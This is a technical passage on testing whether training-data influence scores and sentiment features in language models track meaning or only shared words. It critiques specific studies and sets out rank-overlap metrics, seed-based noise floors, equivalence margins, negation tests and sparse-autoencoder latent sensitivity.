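Kowal and colleagues' complaint is about queries that consist of a single text, so this result doesn't refute it. Dai and colleagues built each query from hundreds of sentence pairs, one sentence grammatical and one not, and measured how strongly the model preferred the grammatical one. The sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so much of the effect of those words probably cancels out. The result suggests that surface matching depends a lot on the query. It also shows that a model doesn't need billions of parameters for its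 influence scores to follow structure.

### Restructured sentences in GPT-2

Liu and Penn tested word order with 50 simple sentences such as "Alexander conquered Persia". They used the passive, the cleft, the topicalised form and a fourth restructuring that moves the verb phrase to the front, as in "Conquered Persia, Alexander did". They inserted the restructured sentences into WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the result, so they had to compute influence only for the fine-tuning texts, not the much larger pretraining set. Unlike the sentences about Astrobia, these variants were in the model's training data.

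They cite *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, for their method of computing influence. This is a slightly awkward choice, because Li and colleagues found that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. Li and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, among other causes.

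Liu and Penn compared influence with sentence embeddings from a model called sBERT on two tasks. In the similarity task, the score is the influence of a restructured sentence on the original. The embedding score is the cosine similarity of the two sentences. In the entity task, they took the subject's name alone, such as "Alexander", and measured the following difference:

$$D(t)=I(t,e)-I(b,e)$$

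Here e is the name, b is the original sentence, and t is the restructured one. The embedding version replaces each influence score with a cosine similarity. If influence depended only on meaning, D would be zero for all four restructurings.

They then used Friedman's test to ask whether the four restructurings differ from one another. For each sentence, the test ranks the four scores from 1 to 4. It then averages the ranks over all the sentences:

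$$\chi^2=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Big)^2$$

In this study n is 50 sentences, k is 4 restructurings, and the barred R is the average rank of restructuring j. If the choice of restructuring makes no difference, every average rank should be close to 2.5 and the statistic should be small. Liu and Penn also repeated the influence tests with invented subjects, as in "Zorvik climbed Everest". The p-values were:

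| Measure | Similarity task | Entity task |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Influence, real names | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.983 |
| Influence, invented names | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.008 |

On the similarity task, both measures distinguish the restructurings but rank them in nearly opposite orders. The embeddings place the passive closest to the original, but the passive has the lowest influence, with a median raw score of about 1.3 million, compared with 3.7 million for sentences with the verb phrase in front. (The raw scores have no unit, so only their relative sizes matter.) The passive's low influence fits the word-order effect in the larger models, since "Persia was conquered by Alexander" is the only one of the four versions that keeps neither "Alexander conquered" nor "conquered Persia" intact.

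Liu and Penn base their main conclusion on the entity task, where the p-value for influence was 0.983. They argue from this that influence functions can be resilient to restructuring where sentence embeddings are not, which they see as evidence of "a deeper encoding of semantics".

However, I(b,e) is the same for all four restructurings of a sentence. Subtracting it doesn't change their ranks, so the original sentence doesn't affect the test. The p-value would be 0.983 whether restructuring preserved the influence or eliminated it.

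According to the scores in the paper's appendix, influence fell in 195 of 200 comparisons, including 49 of the 50 for clefts. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least 49 falls in 50 would be about 5 in 100 trillion. Liu and Penn note that all four restructurings lowered the scores relative to the original, but they don't take this as evidence against invariance.

The position of the subject's name could explain the drop. The original sentence begins with the name, and none of the four restructurings does. If the loss includes these first words, the original's score contains the influence of the name on itself in the same position. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, that term is positive unless the gradient is zero. All four restructurings lack this term, which would explain why they score lower than the original and why they differ so little from one another on average.

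Even among the four, a p-value of 0.983 doesn't prove that the scores are equal. Friedman's test detects a consistent order across sentences, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. For one sentence in the appendix, the passive lowered the score by 12.6 million and fronting the verb phrase lowered it by 39.6 million. To show invariance, a researcher would have to set in advance the largest difference small enough to ignore, then show that the differences fall within that limit.

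The invented names give a cleaner test, since GPT-2 cannot have learned anything about Zorvik during pretraining. The restructurings did differ with these names (p = 0.008), and 175 of the 200 differences were negative. Liu and Penn suggest that when the names are real, knowledge from pretraining helps the model recognize the same content despite the restructuring. That may be right, but they didn't directly test whether the results for real and invented names differ.

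### A correlation across two tasks

Liu and Penn also report a correlation of 0.93 between influence scores and embedding scores, and describe the two as closely linked. Their p-value matches a sample of 400 pairs, which would be the 200 scores from each task combined. The embedding scores for the two tasks fall in very different ranges, with cosine similarities mostly around 0.9 in the first and differences mostly a little below zero in the second.

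The influence scores separate in the same way. Because the raw values run into the millions, Liu and Penn compressed them with the arctangent function, which turns almost every positive score into 1.5708 and almost every negative one into −1.5708, leaving little more than the sign. In the similarity task 193 of the 200 scores are positive, and in the entity task 195 are negative. The correlation therefore mostly reflects which task a score came from. Replacing every influence score with its sign gives a correlation of about 0.94.

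The agreement disappears within each task. If we rank the four restructurings of each sentence by influence and by embedding score, the two rankings have an average correlation of −0.42 for the similarity task and −0.09 for the entity task. So these data are not evidence that influence scores follow sentence embeddings.

The study could be fixed with little extra work. The statistical test should include the original sentence as a fifth condition, and each task needs its own correlation. The set also lacks a distractor, because all four restructurings keep the meaning. A good one would be "Persia conquered Alexander", which has the two names in the same order as the passive but reverses who conquered whom. If influence depends on meaning, the passive should score clearly higher.

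## Rewording the query and comparing the training examples it retrieves

Researchers who don't know which training texts influenced a behaviour can't pick out a training sentence, such as "Alexander conquered Persia", to rewrite. They can instead reword the query and search the training data again. If the influence scores depend on meaning, a paraphrase should retrieve mostly the same training texts, and a distractor, which has similar wording but a different meaning, should retrieve different ones.

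### Comparing ranked lists

Take the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "Washington". The test has six steps:

1. Write several rewordings of the prompt, a distractor and an unrelated query.
2. Check that the model still gives the intended completion after each prompt. If it doesn't, the new list explains a different behaviour.
3. Score the same training texts for every query, with the same approximation to the Hessian.
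4. Compare each ranked list with the list for the original query.
5. Run BM25 on the same queries and texts, and compare its lists in the same way.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on a second model, trained on the same data with a different random seed.

The distractor query should have the same completion as the original, because a different completion could by itself change which training examples are retrieved. "The capital of the United States is" is a suitable distractor because its completion is also "Washington", but the word now refers to a city.

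To save computation, a researcher may run a keyword search first and score only the texts it returns. In this test, the researcher should pool the results for all the queries, because otherwise each query's wording determines which texts can be scored for it.

The unrelated query helps identify lists that hardly depend on the query and would therefore stay much the same under any rewording. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and computed influence from its last layer only, a common shortcut. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments, probably because its own loss gradient was so large that the test comment made little difference to its ranking.

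Ranks are easier to compare across queries than raw scores. A completion to which the model assigns low probability tends to produce a large gradient, which inflates every score for that query. But multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the number of texts that two lists of length k have in common. Two random lists of ten from a million texts would share 0.0001 texts on average, so even one shared text is unlikely to be chance. Overlap ignores the order within the two lists and everything below the cut. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking:

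$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of texts and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of text i. The value is 1 when the two orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Correlating two queries' rankings over a large corpus can mislead, because most texts have almost no influence on any query and their order is mostly noise. Two queries could share all ten top texts and still have a correlation near 0. Keeping only the texts that appear in either top ten doesn't help, because it includes texts that rank high for just one query but excludes those that rank low for both, which pushes the correlation down.

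Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that Schoenegger and Roth used, alongside Spearman's correlation, to compare attribution methods. It works equally well for two queries:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

A_d is the share of texts the two lists have in common down to rank d, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight decreases down the lists. With p = 0.9, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight.

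### Why shared words raise scores

BM25 counts shared words by design. Gradient-based scores can also depend on shared words, and the mechanism is easiest to see in the word-embedding layer, a table that holds one vector of parameters for each token (a word or part of a word).

Yeh and colleagues computed influence in this layer with TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarity over several saved stages of training. A text uses only the vectors of the words it contains, so its gradient is zero for every other word in the table. When we multiply the gradients of two texts, only the words they share remain:

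$$I_{\mathrm{emb}}(z,q)=\sum_{w\,\in\, z\cap q}\nabla_{e_w}L(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_w}L(q)$$

Here e_w is the vector of word w. The formula covers one stage of training and omits the learning rate. As in the earlier sections, a positive score means the example is helpful.

A shared word doesn't always raise the score, because its gradient passes through all the higher layers before it reaches the embedding table and so depends on the rest of the sentence. In one example, two sentences that both used "not" as a negation had a large gradient product for that word. The product was small when one of the sentences used it in "not only ... but", and negative when both sentences used a negation but had different labels.

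The sum also shows which word links two texts. One training sentence influenced one test sentence mainly through "lazy" and another mainly through "end". The link can be accidental. For a long test comment that included "assimilating", one of the two most helpful training comments began "Hey Asspro", and the token "ass" linked them. The software had probably split both words after their first three letters. Replacing "assimilating" with "absorbing" would remove this link without changing what the comment says.

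The formula is exact only if the model uses the table for input and nothing else. GPT-2 and some other language models also use the table's vectors to predict the next word. Each prediction assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, so each training text produces some gradient for every word's vector.

Deeper layers have no separate parameters for each word, but shared words still matter there. Suppose a layer multiplies its input at position t by a weight matrix W. Write aₜ for that input and δₜ for the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The similarity of two texts' gradients for W is then:

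$$\big\langle\nabla_W L(z),\nabla_W L(q)\big\rangle=\sum_{s,t}\big(a_s^{z}\cdot a_t^{q}\big)\big(\delta_s^{z}\cdot\delta_t^{q}\big)$$

In the lower layers, the inputs are still close to the individual words, so a shared word makes the first factor large. In the upper layers, the output gradients depend strongly on the next word, so a shared completion makes the second factor large. This fits the word matches that Grosse and colleagues found in those layers for their inflation query.

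### Texts without shared words

Two texts with no words in common can still have a nonzero embedding influence score, because many models add a special token at the start and end of every text. The gradients of these tokens depend on the whole text. Yeh and colleagues give an example of two sentences without a common word, one with "annoying" and "think" and the other with "boring" and "thinks". The start and end tokens gave this pair a similarity of 1.15. For a third sentence with a different meaning, the value was −0.05.

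They tested this on the toxic comments by restricting the search to the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. When they removed the most helpful of these and retrained the model, its prediction for the correct class fell by 0.018 on average. When they computed the scores without the common tokens, the prediction rose by 0.003 instead. With the start and end tokens alone, it fell by 0.008, so punctuation and frequent words probably carried part of the signal. These differences are small, with standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.005.

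The test worked only when Yeh and colleagues kept the word vectors fixed during training. When the vectors could change as usual, no method selected comments whose removal lowered the prediction. The researchers suspect that fixed vectors help training on one word affect predictions for similar words. If two synonyms start with nearly the same vector and keep it, whatever the higher layers learn from one also applies to the other, but vectors that can change may drift apart.

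To make links between synonyms visible, they also built a variant that multiplies the gradients of different words if the words' vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7. It uses only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text, and matches each word to at most one other. According to an earlier version of the paper, this changed little. Removing helpful toxic comments lowered the prediction by 0.103 with synonym matching and by 0.104 without it. On news articles, the falls were 0.142 and 0.152. (A later version prints much weaker results for the synonym variant, but they contradict its own text.)

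Yeh and colleagues don't test why the variant made so little difference. One likely reason is that "dull" and "tedious" have separate vectors, so training on "tedious" doesn't change the vector for "dull". The product of their gradients therefore describes an effect that this layer doesn't produce. The start and end tokens may also have already captured the similarity of the texts, leaving little for synonyms to add.

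### Stating a fact and moving the model

BM25's reputation comes largely from fact tracing, the task of finding the training texts behind a fact that a model has learned. Results on this task depend on which texts count as correct. According to Dai and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues counted a text as relevant in 2022 if it entailed the fact. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 beat TrackStar by a similar standard, but TrackStar did better when they measured how further training on a text affected the model.

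Both results can be right. A sentence that states who the first President was nearly always contains "President" and "Washington", the words BM25 matches. But a model trained on thousands of statements of this fact has little left to learn from one more, so the gradient may be tiny. An account of Washington's inauguration could have more influence even if it never calls him the first President.

This matters when the query is reworded, because most paraphrases of a factual question keep its names. BM25 could return a fairly stable list of training examples for them even though it ignores meaning. A stable list for a factual query is therefore weak evidence that a method does more than match words, particularly if the completion is a rare name that every version of the query shares.

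Word matching also works better for some behaviours than for others. Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer's similarity measure with TF-IDF, a search formula that, like BM25, gives more weight to rare shared words. This improved the choice of influential texts for toxic comments and news topics, where single words are strong clues. It didn't help when the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which, they point out, a single negation can reverse the answer.

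For each of five fine-tuning datasets, Schoenegger and Roth looked for the text whose five nearest neighbours overlapped most between two methods. Between raw gradients and BM25, the largest overlap was only one neighbour on four of the datasets and two on the fifth. Between raw gradients and a text-embedding model, it ranged from two to four. Their version of BM25 compares texts by how they score against all the other texts, so it is less strict than a plain keyword search. Even so, the similarity between raw gradients clearly did not depend only on which words the texts shared.

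The gradients didn't always group texts by subject either. Some neighbourhoods contained both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. Neither kind of answer solves a task, which may be why their gradients are similar. A distractor that calls for the same kind of answer as the original query could therefore retrieve the same training examples, even if it shares no words with the query.

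The grammar study by Dai and colleagues compared lists of training sentences by removing each list from the training data and measuring the model's accuracy. Besides random sentences, they removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the query according to BM25. This lowered accuracy less than removing the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the grammatical phenomenon being tested, although the average BM25 score of the influential sentences was only about half as high.

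For five phenomena, the researchers could also remove 60,000 sentences that contained the construction. This did less harm than removing the influential sentences that lacked it. Similarly, a text that states a fact may not be the one that influences the model. The comparison between the two removals slightly favours the influential sentences, because the researchers took those from the top of a ranking and drew the others at random.

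They also compared the influential lists for different phenomena. Two random lists of this size from their corpus would share about 2.5% of their sentences. Lists for phenomena in different grammatical categories shared 5.8% on average, and lists for phenomena in the same category shared 11.7%. Even an unrelated query's list may therefore overlap with the original's more than chance predicts, so that overlap has to be measured.

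One pair of phenomena from different categories shared 14.1% of their retrieved training examples, probably because the test sentences for both contained relative clauses. Retrieval seems to depend partly on how the researchers built the query sentences, so a paraphrase that adds a relative clause might retrieve different examples.

### The noise floor

Suppose a reworded query retrieves six of the original ten training examples. To judge whether four changes are many, we need to know how many examples would change if we retrained the model and kept the original wording.

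Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, measured this with a consistency score. They select the most influential training examples in each of R training runs and average the overlap over all pairs of runs:

$$C=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}$$

S_i is the set of examples from run i, and the score is 1 if every run selects the same examples. When lists match only in part, the score looks lower than top-k overlap. Two lists of ten that share seven texts have 13 different texts between them, so they score 7/13, or 0.54, while their top-k overlap is 7/10.

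The researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, changing only the random seeds between runs. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK had low consistency, while the researchers' own method, f-INE, was much more consistent. Influence scores were also sensitive to the order of the data. One image had a high influence when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it swapped places with another image of the same class.

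For each training example, f-INE looks at the whole spread of gradient similarities during a single training run. At many points, it measures how similar the query's gradient is to that of a batch with the example and to that of a batch without it. This produces two sets of numbers, and the influence is a measure of how easily a threshold can tell them apart:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

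Here α and β are the two error rates at that threshold, and the inverse of Φ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 2, so the two sets are about two standard deviations apart. The method tries many thresholds and keeps the μ with the largest magnitude.

Panda and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with three seeds on data that included biased instructions. They measured variation as the standard deviation of an example's score across the seeds, divided by the size of its average score. On the full dataset, this variation was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Part of that gap may come from dividing by the average score, which gives large values when scores are close to zero. LESS scores can be that small because LESS averages similarities, while f-INE avoids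 small scores by keeping the largest μ.

A method that always returned the same list would score 1 for consistency, even if the list was wrong. Better evidence for f-INE is that the top 20% of its ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about one topic, compared with 44% for LESS.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the definition of influence should include randomness. Training on the same data can produce many different models, so they define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of results with and without that example in the training data. Researchers can compare the distributions' averages, variances or whole shapes, and each comparison may rank the examples differently. In a small regression problem, one data point shifted the average most, but a different point changed the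 distribution most. Removing the point that changed the distribution most barely moved the average but made the results far less certain.

They also reconsider the finding that influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining badly, and describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect that takes many training runs to detect, so a poor match with a single retraining is weak evidence against influence functions. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a shift of δ when single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ takes about 16σ²/δ² runs with the example and as many without it. If the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation, each group needs about 1,600 runs.

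Training runs used to estimate the noise floor should differ in everything that normally varies between runs. The five models of Dai and colleagues had different starting weights but saw the data in the same order, so their agreement may overstate how well fully independent runs would agree. Schoenegger and Roth trained only one model for each combination of base model and dataset, so there is no way to estimate how much their neighbourhoods would change by chance.

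Nobody can retrain a large commercial model to find its noise floor. A partial check that takes less compute is to rerun the attribution method and change only its random choices, such as the projection that compresses the gradients. This misses all the variation from training, so the true floor is probably higher.

### When a list counts as stable

Finding no statistically significant drop in overlap after rewording doesn't show that the list of retrieved examples is stable, because a small study will often fail to detect even a large drop. Similarly, Friedman's test couldn't prove that Liu and Penn's restructured sentences had equal influence.

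A claim of stability needs an equivalence margin, the largest drop in overlap the researcher is willing to ignore. For each query, the researcher subtracts the overlap between rewordings from the overlap between seeds. If the whole confidence interval for the average difference lies below the margin, the data support stability.

Researchers need to set the margin for how much the list may change before they see the results, and the margin should depend on what the list is for. Someone who wants to know what kind of text lies behind a behaviour can tolerate more changes than someone who will delete or pay for individual texts. If the margin is as wide as the drop caused by a real change of meaning, the test can't distinguish a paraphrase from a query that means something else.

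In this invented example, a researcher studies 40 factual queries like the one about the first President and compares top-ten lists. The table shows the average overlap with the original list.

| What changes | Example | Shared texts out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training seed | The first President of the United States was Washington | 7 |
| The wording of the query | America's earliest head of state was Washington | 6 |
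| The meaning of the query (distractor) | The capital of the United States is Washington | 6 |
| Everything (unrelated query) | Plants take in carbon dioxide | 0 |

The researcher set a margin of two texts. The average drop from seeds to rewordings is one text, and if the drops for single queries have a standard deviation of 2.4, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. The drop is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the whole interval is within the margin, so the researcher can claim stability. With only ten queries, the interval would run from −0.4 to 2.4. The drop would not be significant, but the researcher couldn't claim stability, because the drop could still be larger than two.

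The ranking looks stable so far, but the distractor contradicts the apparent evidence from the unrelated query that the ranking depends on the question. The distractor asks about a city, yet it retrieves as many of the original texts as a paraphrase about the man does. If the ranking followed meaning, the distractor's overlap should have been much closer to the unrelated query's.

The table doesn't show whether the same six texts return each time. For a single query with these numbers, at least two of the original ten must appear in all three lists, because any two sets of six drawn from ten texts share at least two. Reading those texts is a good start. If they are news reports from Washington, D.C., the shared completion is the most likely reason they were retrieved. The reworded prompt shares only the words "of" and "was" with the original, so the stability probably comes from "Washington"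 too.

A further query, "The star of the film Training Day was Denzel", can test whether the overlap comes from a shared word, because it is also completed by "Washington" but has nothing to do with presidents or capitals. If it also retrieves about six of the ten texts, that word is enough to explain the overlap. If it retrieves none, the ranking may depend on the United States as a subject or on a combination of words, and the researcher needs distractors that distinguish these possibilities.

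The researcher can also remove most of what the two scores share by subtracting a text's score for the distractor from its score for the original. Because an influence score is linear in the query's gradient, the result is the text's influence on the difference between the two losses. A news report that merely mentions "Washington" should support both completions about equally and so rank lower, while a text about the first presidency should stay near the top.

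Dai and colleagues use a similar contrast when they score a model's preference for a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one, and Kowal and colleagues avoid relying on a single query by scoring influence on a feature. Subtracting scores also has a drawback, because the difference contains the noise of both. The new list therefore needs to be compared between seeds too, and only retraining, as Sindlinger and colleagues did on filtered corpora, can confirm that its texts matter.

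## Testing whether a sentiment feature survives rewording

A feature test needs no training texts, unlike influence scores, which compare a query with them. It only examines how the finished model represents its input. If a model has a sentiment feature, "The film was dull" and "The movie was tedious" should score about the same on that feature, and "The film was never dull" should score differently.

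### Finding and scoring the feature

The researcher runs the model on positive and negative texts and records the activations a(x) at one layer. The simplest sentiment direction v is again the average activation on the positive texts minus the average on the negative ones. A trained probe finds the direction by classification instead. It is usually a logistic regression, which adjusts weights w and a constant b until this formula predicts the labels well:

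$$\Pr(\text{positive}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot a(x)-b)}$$

The vector v is then the probe's weights, scaled to unit length. A probe can use small, reliable differences that hardly affect the averages, but it can also use quirks of its training sentences. Either way, the score s(x) is the dot product v · a(x).

If v is (0.6, −0.8) and the activation is (−3, 2), the score is −1.8 − 1.6 = −3.4. A text has one activation vector per token, so the researcher also has to decide whether to average them or use only one, such as the last token's.

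A sparse autoencoder learns its latents without labels, so the researcher has to search them for one that is active on, for example, unfavourable reviews. The latent's value is a dot product plus a constant, but the autoencoder sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. One latent therefore covers only one side of the sentiment scale, and the researcher needs another for favourable reviews.

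### From one neuron to one direction

The best-known early sentiment feature was a single unit, the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. According to *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019), the network also rated reviews as well as the best systems built for that purpose, and one unit was responsible for the decision. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) explains how to find such a unit by plotting the values of the hidden units on several sets of labelled reviews and looking for one whose values fall into two groups. Fixing that unit at +1 or −1 while the network generates a review makes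 the review positive or negative.

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction instead of a single unit. They used five methods to find it in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Two of these, mean difference and logistic regression, gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The lowest similarity between the directions from any two methods was 0.73, and the similarity between a random direction and any of the five never exceeded 0.03.

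They also tested whether a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, uses the direction. They replaced a review's value along it with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment, and counted how often the model's verdict reversed. When they used the mean difference as the direction, the verdict reversed for 82% of the reviews built from their template but only 17% of real film reviews. With a direction learned by optimising this replacement, the figures were 100% and 54%. The drop shows that success on one template is weak evidence of success on ordinary text, although real reviews differ from the template in more than wording.

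Du and colleagues tested the single direction on more varied wording. They took 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and had GPT-4o write each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. They fitted the direction on some of the events and compared it with the average difference between good and bad versions of the others, which gave median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. For a single pair of texts, the cosine was typically only about 0.41 to 0.55, because the direction captures a limited share of the squared length of that pair's difference. Averaging raises the cosine by cancelling whatever is specific to one event.

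The low value for single pairs doesn't make the score unreliable, because a dot product ignores everything at right angles to v. Much of the information about tone seems to lie in that ignored part. When the researchers added tone components from it to Llama's activations, judges chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. Measuring how far the score itself moves when the wording changes requires a separate test.

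### Comparing the spread with the gap

The test compares two quantities. The gap is the difference between the average scores of positive and negative texts. The spread is how much the scores vary among rewordings of the same text:

$$G=\bar s_{P}-\bar s_{N},\qquad W=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_i},\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{W}{G}$$

P and N stand for the positive and negative texts, Varᵢ is the variance of the scores among the rewordings of text i, and n is the number of original texts. A small ratio means rewording a text moves its score much less than changing its verdict does. If the ratio is 0.25 and the scores are roughly normal, the midpoint between the positive and negative averages lies two standard deviations from each, so about 2% of rewordings fall on the wrong side of it, compared with about 16% at a ratio of 0.5.

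1. Fit v on one set of reviews and test it on another. All rewordings of a review belong in the same set, which is why Du and colleagues divided their data by event.
2. Choose the layer before scoring any rewording. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which compares emotion directions with sentiment probes, chooses its layers by how well the directions recognise emotions and ignores the sentiment labels.
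3. Measure the gap and the spread.
4. Score the distractors, including negations.
5. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length as v.

The random directions show how large a gap can arise by chance. A direction unrelated to sentiment may have a tiny spread, but that isn't useful if its gap is also tiny.

Suppose positive reviews average 4 and negative ones −4, so the gap is 8. The table gives invented scores for the control set from the section on writing reworded texts. The last column is the ratio r(x) from the same section.

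| Text | Score | r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| The film was dull and far too long. | −4.2 | 1 |
| The movie was tedious and much too lengthy. | −3.9 | 0.93 |
| The film was far too long, and it was dull. | −4.1 | 0.98 |
| This movie bored me and should have ended much sooner. | −0.9 | 0.23 |
| The film was never dull and not too long. | −2.9 | 0.70 |
| After a long and far too dull day, the film was bliss. | 2.8 | −0.63 |
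| The film was French and two hours long. | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| My sister keeps two goats behind the barn. | 0.1 | 0 |

The full paraphrase loses more than three quarters of the original's score. All three rewordings keep the negative sign, so counting signs alone would make the feature look perfectly stable. The standard deviation of the original and its rewordings is 1.59, or 20% of the gap, but it falls to 0.15, or 2% of the gap, when the full paraphrase is excluded. An average over many reviews could easily hide this failure, so the lowest r(x) among the rewordings is also worth reporting.

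The paraphrase may be milder, and human ratings of its intensity would show whether it is. Or the direction may respond mainly to adjectives. Tigges and colleagues fitted theirs at the adjectives of the template, but in the paraphrase the verb "bored" expresses the judgement. Scoring sentences such as "I hated this film" would test whether the direction also responds to verbs.

The researcher may also have read the activations at the wrong position. Tigges and colleagues found that models also store a summary of the sentiment at commas, full stops and nouns. When they deleted the sentiment direction only at commas, the model lost nearly half as much accuracy as when they deleted it everywhere. A score from one adjective misses this summary, and an average over all tokens dilutes it with neutral words.

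A drop in magnitude matters if the score is used to rank texts. A search for the most negative reviews would rank "This movie bored me" far below "The movie was tedious", even if both writers disliked the film equally.

### Negation and layers

The sentence with "never dull" is mildly favourable but still scores −2.9 in the table. The sentence about bliss contains all the words of the original yet scores positive, so the score is not just a sum over individual words. The feature fails on negation in particular, perhaps because the researcher read the activations too early.

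Tigges and colleagues scored 27 negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", along a sentiment direction at the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. The score changed sign between these layers for 78 to 100% of the words, depending on how they had found the direction. With the mean-difference direction, 89% of the words changed sign and the median flip was 45%, compared with 107% for the method that optimises the replacement. The size of the change can therefore be far off even when the sign is right. All 27 examples contain a negation, so a proper test would also need to show that words without one keep their sign.

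*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that models move "not" to the word it negates in early layers and that later layers play little role. It also argues that simple addition cannot explain how models understand negation. If "never" only added a fixed amount to the score, it would move "dull" and "lively" the same way, whereas a real negation moves them in opposite directions. The control set should therefore include "never lively" as well as "never dull". If a feature gets only one right, it may be responding to "never" as a positive or negative word by itself.

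### When shared words outweigh meaning

Rizwan and colleagues measured how often word overlap misleads a model's representation of a whole sentence. They used triplets of an original sentence (the anchor), a paraphrase and a distractor:

- anchor: "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
- paraphrase: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes."
- distractor: "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes."

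A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. For layer ℓ, the success rate is:

$$SR_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(o,p,w)}\mathbf 1\big[D_\ell(o,p)<\min\{D_\ell(o,w),\,D_\ell(p,w)\}\big]$$

Here o is the anchor, p the paraphrase, w the distractor and N the number of triplets. D is the distance between two sentences' activations after scaling them to unit length. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third.

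The researchers ran 125,000 comparisons on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts, and used another 4,752 samples from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions. Most CounterFact distractors change a name. The captions keep the scene similar but change an object, an attribute or a relation, so that a motorcycle inside a building is now parked outside it. The results depended on the type of model:

| Model type | CounterFact | SugarCrepe++ |
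|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3) | Many failures in lower and middle layers, fewer in later ones | Failures still frequent in the upper layers |
| Instruction-tuned versions | Like the pretrained models up to the middle, then a faster rise | Failures still frequent in the upper layers |
| Embedding models (Qwen3, KaLM) | Almost no failures | Good when an object changes, poor when only an attribute or relation does |

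Embedding models are trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, so their failures on attributes are the most informative. For the other models, averaging activations over the tokens generally worked better than using the last token, though the difference was smaller on the captions. With averaged activations, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered.

A linear classifier was worst at identifying the word at each position in those same middle layers. Sentence comparisons based on these layers were also among the most misled by word overlap, so difficulty recovering words from a layer does not show that it compares sentences by meaning.

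Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, found that their sentiment directions carried over to real reviews best at intermediate layers. The two results can both be true, because a distance between sentences depends on the whole activation, while a sentiment score depends on only one direction in it. Researchers therefore can't use general results about sentence similarity to choose a layer for a sentiment feature.

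The triplets can test a feature if differences between scores replace the distances and the distractor changes the sentiment. A perfect sentiment feature would give all three pizza sentences the same score, so noise would decide whether that triplet succeeded. In the film example, the score for the "tedious" paraphrase differs from the original's by 0.3 and the score for the "never dull" distractor differs by 1.3, so the triplet succeeds. With "This movie bored me" as the paraphrase, the difference is 3.3, which is larger than the distractor's, so the triplet fails.

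### Do autoencoder latents stay active?

A direction gives every text some score, but a sparse autoencoder latent can disappear altogether. In the TopK design, the autoencoder scores all its latents for each activation, keeps only the k highest and sets any negative ones among them to zero. A latent's sensitivity is the probability that it stays active when the text changes but the meaning doesn't:

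$$S_i=\Pr\big[\text{latent } i \text{ active on } x' \;\big|\; \text{latent } i \text{ active on } x\big]$$

A latent can have low sensitivity, meaning that it often fails to activate on texts similar to those that activate it, even if its description seems clear. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly generated texts that resembled the ones that had activated them. Most latents had high sensitivity, but of 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly would not reveal these failures, because it leaves out similar texts that don't activate the latent.

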